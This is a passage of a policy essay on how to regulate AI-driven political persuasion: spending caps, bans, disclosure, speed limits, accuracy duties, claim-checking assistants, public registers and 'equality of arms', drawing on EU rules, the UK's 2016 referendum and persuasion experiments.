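The $300,000 cap and the equal grant make the contest about equally fair, but the public has 440,000 conversations under the cap and more than 2 million with the grant. The grant is clearly better for voters if the conversations are accurate, but the cap is better if they are mostly a nuisance. Under the lower cap, the movement gets more than half of the conversations because the cap doesn't limit its volunteers' time.

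Open-weight models weaken a cap only somewhat. A regulator can't easily count the conversations a campaign runs on its own computers, but most of the money goes to finding people to talk to. The campaign has to pay a phone company or an advertising platform for that, and those companies keep records.

### Bans and what happened in Europe

A legislature could ban AI persuasion in elections altogether. South Korea has a narrower ban on AI-made deepfakes in campaigning during the 90 days before an election. The EU's AI Act instead classes AI meant to influence how people vote as high-risk. Once the relevant provisions apply, companies that make such systems will have to meet extra requirements, for instance on documentation and human oversight. Large suppliers can meet these requirements more easily than a charity that has adapted an open model.

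The EU's regulation on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, was meant to set conditions on political ads, not ban them. It requires the ads to carry a label naming the sponsor and a notice with details such as the amount paid. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people have explicitly agreed to it, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or ethnicity. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political ads there.

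The EU regulation was meant to make online political advertising more transparent. Google and Meta, which run the largest platforms, decided that the rules were too difficult to comply with and stopped selling political ads in the EU.

Rich parties lost a place to outspend poor ones, but newcomers who couldn't afford television also lost cheap online ads. Politicians with a million followers could still post to them for free. A small party with no following and no television budget probably lost the most. It is too early to say how much this has affected election results. Legislators should expect some companies to stop selling political ads when a rule is costly and political customers bring in little money. American broadcasters can't do this to federal candidates, because they have a duty to give them reasonable access.

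A ban on AI persuasion would be even harder to enforce, because campaigns could run an open-weight model privately. As with OpenAI's ban on campaigning, those that broke the rule would gain an advantage over those that obeyed it. A ban would also restrict more speech than any other rule here, including speech by people who need help making their case. It makes most sense for specific uses that are harmful no matter who is responsible, such as faking a recording of an opponent.

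### Telling people that it is AI

Disclosure is much more popular with legislators. More than half of American states have passed laws on AI-made political material. Most of these laws deal with deepfakes that could deceive voters and allow them if they are labeled, although Texas and Minnesota ban some outright before an election. The laws mainly concern images, audio and video, so they usually do not cover truthful written conversations. Since 2019, California has forbidden people to use a bot online to influence a vote while misleading others into thinking it is human. That law covers websites and apps but may not cover text messages.

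Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70% of the AI-made campaign videos found by the Wesleyan Media Project didn't disclose their use of AI. Viewers in 2026 therefore couldn't treat a missing label as a sign that a video was real. The unlabeled videos weren't necessarily illegal, because some states have no disclosure law and many laws wouldn't apply to an ad that used AI only to replace stock footage of a handshake.

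Labelling a message as AI-written also does little to make it less persuasive. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written argument about a policy. The researchers told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues say there is only weak evidence so far that people will dismiss arguments they know to be AI-generated.

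Labels can still be useful because people may want to know what they are talking to, even if it doesn't change their opinion. A label that destroyed an honest argument's effect would also be unfair to whoever needed AI to write it. But labels are unlikely to reduce the advantage of the side with the better AI. Telling people whose side the AI is on might matter more, since perceived bias made ChatGPT less persuasive.

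Disclosure can also reduce inequality by letting opponents respond. According to the FCC, American broadcasters must post each request for political airtime in an online public file within a business day, so a rival can look up who is buying time. Nothing similar exists for a campaign's private conversations with voters.

A public register could list each large campaign's chatbot, its sponsor, its instructions and how many conversations it has held. It should also let anyone try the chatbot, but it shouldn't publish the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues kept most of their transcripts private because they often contain personal data, and because someone could train a more persuasive model on transcripts that show how much each listener's views changed.

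A register would deter little speech as long as it exempted small groups from the paperwork. It would favour neither incumbents nor challengers. The duty would fall on the campaign whatever model it used, so campaigns couldn't avoid it by using open-weight models. But a foreign government running fake accounts would ignore it.

### Slower and shorter messages

A rule could limit how quickly an AI replies and how much it writes, much as the water clock limited speeches in Athenian courts. Such limits could remove an AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders, since an AI held to a debater's pace and length did no better than coached debaters.

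But those debaters were about twice as persuasive as ordinary people, and a slowed AI can still hold a million conversations at once, at almost no extra cost. If volunteers are as persuasive as the ordinary people in the experiments, slowing the AI raises the movement's share only from 10.3% to 10.7%. The rule narrows the gap between a person and a machine in one conversation, but barely affects the gap between someone who can pay for 100,000 conversations and someone who can pay for a million.

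Supporters of a speed limit could argue that slower messages give listeners time to think. Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether the AI's long, rapid messages had left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, because opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade sooner. But the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. This weakens the case for a speed limit, though it isn't conclusive.

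Listeners would lose information too, since the slowed AI made only about a third as many factual claims. People could easily get around a limit by using an open-weight model, unless phone companies and messaging apps enforced it. But the limit would apply to every viewpoint equally and give officials little discretion to favour their friends. A limit would make more sense in a tribunal or a public consultation, where thousands of long AI-written submissions could overwhelm the people who have to read them.

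### Help for listeners

The remaining rules strengthen the audience and leave speakers as they are. Listeners can't tell which claims are false, so accuracy depends on the people who build and run the AI. A law could make that responsibility explicit. For example, a campaign that ran a chatbot might have to test a sample of the chatbot's claims, correct errors and keep the results for an auditor.

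A duty to be accurate would reduce the advantage of persuaders who invent facts when they run out of true ones. It would also be risky, because many political claims are predictions or judgments, and a government with the power to punish inaccurate claims might use it first against its critics. Requiring a reasonable process for checking claims is safer than letting officials decide what is true, but a careless auditor could still do harm.

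Software that checks claims for the listener avoids most of these problems. In the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used software to pick out the factual claims in each conversation and search the web to verify them. A voter's phone could do much the same during the conversation. Suppose a campaign's AI makes 37 claims, seven of them false. An assistant that caught 80% of false claims and wrongly questioned 5% of true ones would flag five or six of the false claims and one or two of the true ones.

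The assistant runs on the listener's side, so it would work no matter which model the persuader used, even a privately altered one. This is an advantage over any rule that depends on controlling the persuader's software. The assistant also restricts nobody's speech, and it helps most where the listener has little time or education. Those listeners may be the least likely to install it, so it would be better as a free, standard part of phones and messaging apps. The company that supplied it would gain influence over what millions of people believed, so the assistant would need outside testing for bias.

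Voters have to hear the other side to learn what a speaker left out, because checking the speaker's claims won't reveal it. Before German elections, a public agency runs a website called Wahl-O-Mat, which asks people about a few dozen political statements and compares their answers with the parties' own. The parties also give their reasons, so voters can read several sides in one place. People use the site millions of times in a national campaign.

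A law could go further and require a large campaign's chatbot to end each conversation with a link to its main opponent's chatbot. If 5% of the lobby's million listeners followed the link, the movement would gain 50,000 conversations. At 5 cents each, these would cost the movement about $2,500, because the lobby would already have paid to find these people. The movement's share of all conversations would rise from 12% to about 16%, and everyone who followed the link would have heard both sides. An American court might well object to making a campaign advertise its opponent, and someone would have to decide who counted as the main opponent.

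### Equality of arms

The law of fair trials offers a way to combine several of these rules. European human rights law requires "equality of arms" in court. Each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent, though the two sides don't need equally good lawyers.

In the best-known example, McDonald's sued two London activists, Helen Steel and David Morris, for libel over a leaflet. The company had specialist lawyers, while the activists had little money and no right to legal aid, so they mostly defended themselves, with some volunteer help, in a trial that lasted 313 days. In *Steel and Morris v. United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that the lack of legal aid had made the trial unfair.

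This standard compares each side's means with the opponent's, so it avoids the main difficulty with a sufficient minimum, which is that what counts as "good enough" depends on what the other side has. If a landlord brings an AI legal system to a housing tribunal, the tribunal could give the tenant access to a comparable one, or more time and help from a human adviser. The landlord would lose only an advantage that had little to do with the merits of the case.

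Britain used a version of the idea in its 2016 referendum on EU membership. The Electoral Commission chose a lead campaign for each side. Each campaign could spend up to £7 million and was entitled to a public grant of up to £600,000, a free mailing to voters and free broadcasts. A town could do the same on a small scale for the road by giving Ruth's and Daniel's groups the same AI, the same spending limit and a joint mailing with a link to each group's chatbot.

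The referendum also showed how such a scheme can fail. Before the strictest limits began, the government spent about £9.3 million on a leaflet arguing for its own side. The Electoral Commission later found that the lead campaign for leaving had worked with another group and, in doing so, exceeded its spending limit by almost £450,000. The Commission fined it £61,000. It would not be hard to restrict early spending or raise the fines, but the people who wrote the rules had an interest in the result.

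Equality of arms works best when there are two clear sides and somebody has to listen to both. A court case meets both conditions. A referendum has two sides, but voters don't have to listen to both. An election with nine parties meets neither condition, and giving equal resources to everyone on the ballot would encourage people to run just to get them.

### Which rule serves which norm

No rule serves all five fairness norms from the road case, so the choice depends partly on which kind of unfairness matters most. "Works" in the open-weight column means a campaign couldn't easily escape the rule, or cancel its benefit, by running its own copy of a model.

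| Rule | Norm it serves best | Inequality it reduces | Cost to speech | With open-weight models | Effect on incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal terms of sale | Equal opportunity | Access to the best tools | Low | Matters less | Little protection |
| Public grants or airtime | Sufficient minimum | Money and reach | None | Works | Protects them if past votes set the shares |
| Vouchers | Proportion to support | Money | None | Works | Little protection |
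| Spending caps | Equal opportunity | Money | High for big spenders | Mostly works | Weakened them in Britain and Brazil |
| Bans | Equal capacity | Tools | Very high | Fails | Favours people already well known |
| Disclosure | No domination | Knowledge of what rivals say | Low | Works for open campaigns | Neutral |
| Speed and length limits | Equal capacity | Machine against human | Moderate | Needs phone companies' help | Neutral |
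| Accuracy duties | None directly, but protects listeners | Advantage from invented facts | Moderate to high | Works for open campaigns | Risky if officials judge truth |
| Checking assistants | None directly, but protects listeners | Ability to check claims | None | Works | Neutral |
| Equality of arms | Sufficient minimum, judged against the opponent | Whatever puts one side far behind | Depends on the remedy | Works | Depends on who sets the rules |

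Some of the rules work better together. Public money can bring a poor campaign up to a useful level, and a generous cap can stop a rich campaign from going so far beyond that level that the help makes little difference. A public register would then help each side answer the other. Combining public provision with a ban would make much less sense, because the public would be paying for AI conversations that only campaigns breaking the ban could hold.

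### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Few writers on persuasive AI in these two years proposed a rule for sharing it between rival campaigns. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, expect cheap chatbots to help campaigns that can't afford large staffs, but leave open how to govern the technology. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap, widely available AI could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, but they emphasize using model training, instructions and oversight to keep it accurate.

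*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, makes the most direct proposal about access. It lists persuasion among the abilities that could help a small group seize power, and recommends that developers share powerful AI capabilities with several independent groups so that no small group has them to itself. This serves the norm of no domination because it would prevent a president or a company's chief executive from being the only person with a very persuasive model, but it wouldn't give Ruth the same model as Daniel.

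Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *Rewiring Democracy* (2025) for public AI, meaning models built and controlled by public institutions as an alternative to those of private companies. Switzerland took a step in this direction in September 2025, when two of its public universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model, and publicly documented its training data and methods. A town that wanted to lend both sides of a referendum the same AI could start from a model like this, without needing a supplier's permission or accepting the supplier's chosen slant. The town would still have to make sure that the model argued both cases equally well and that each side could find people willing to talk to it.
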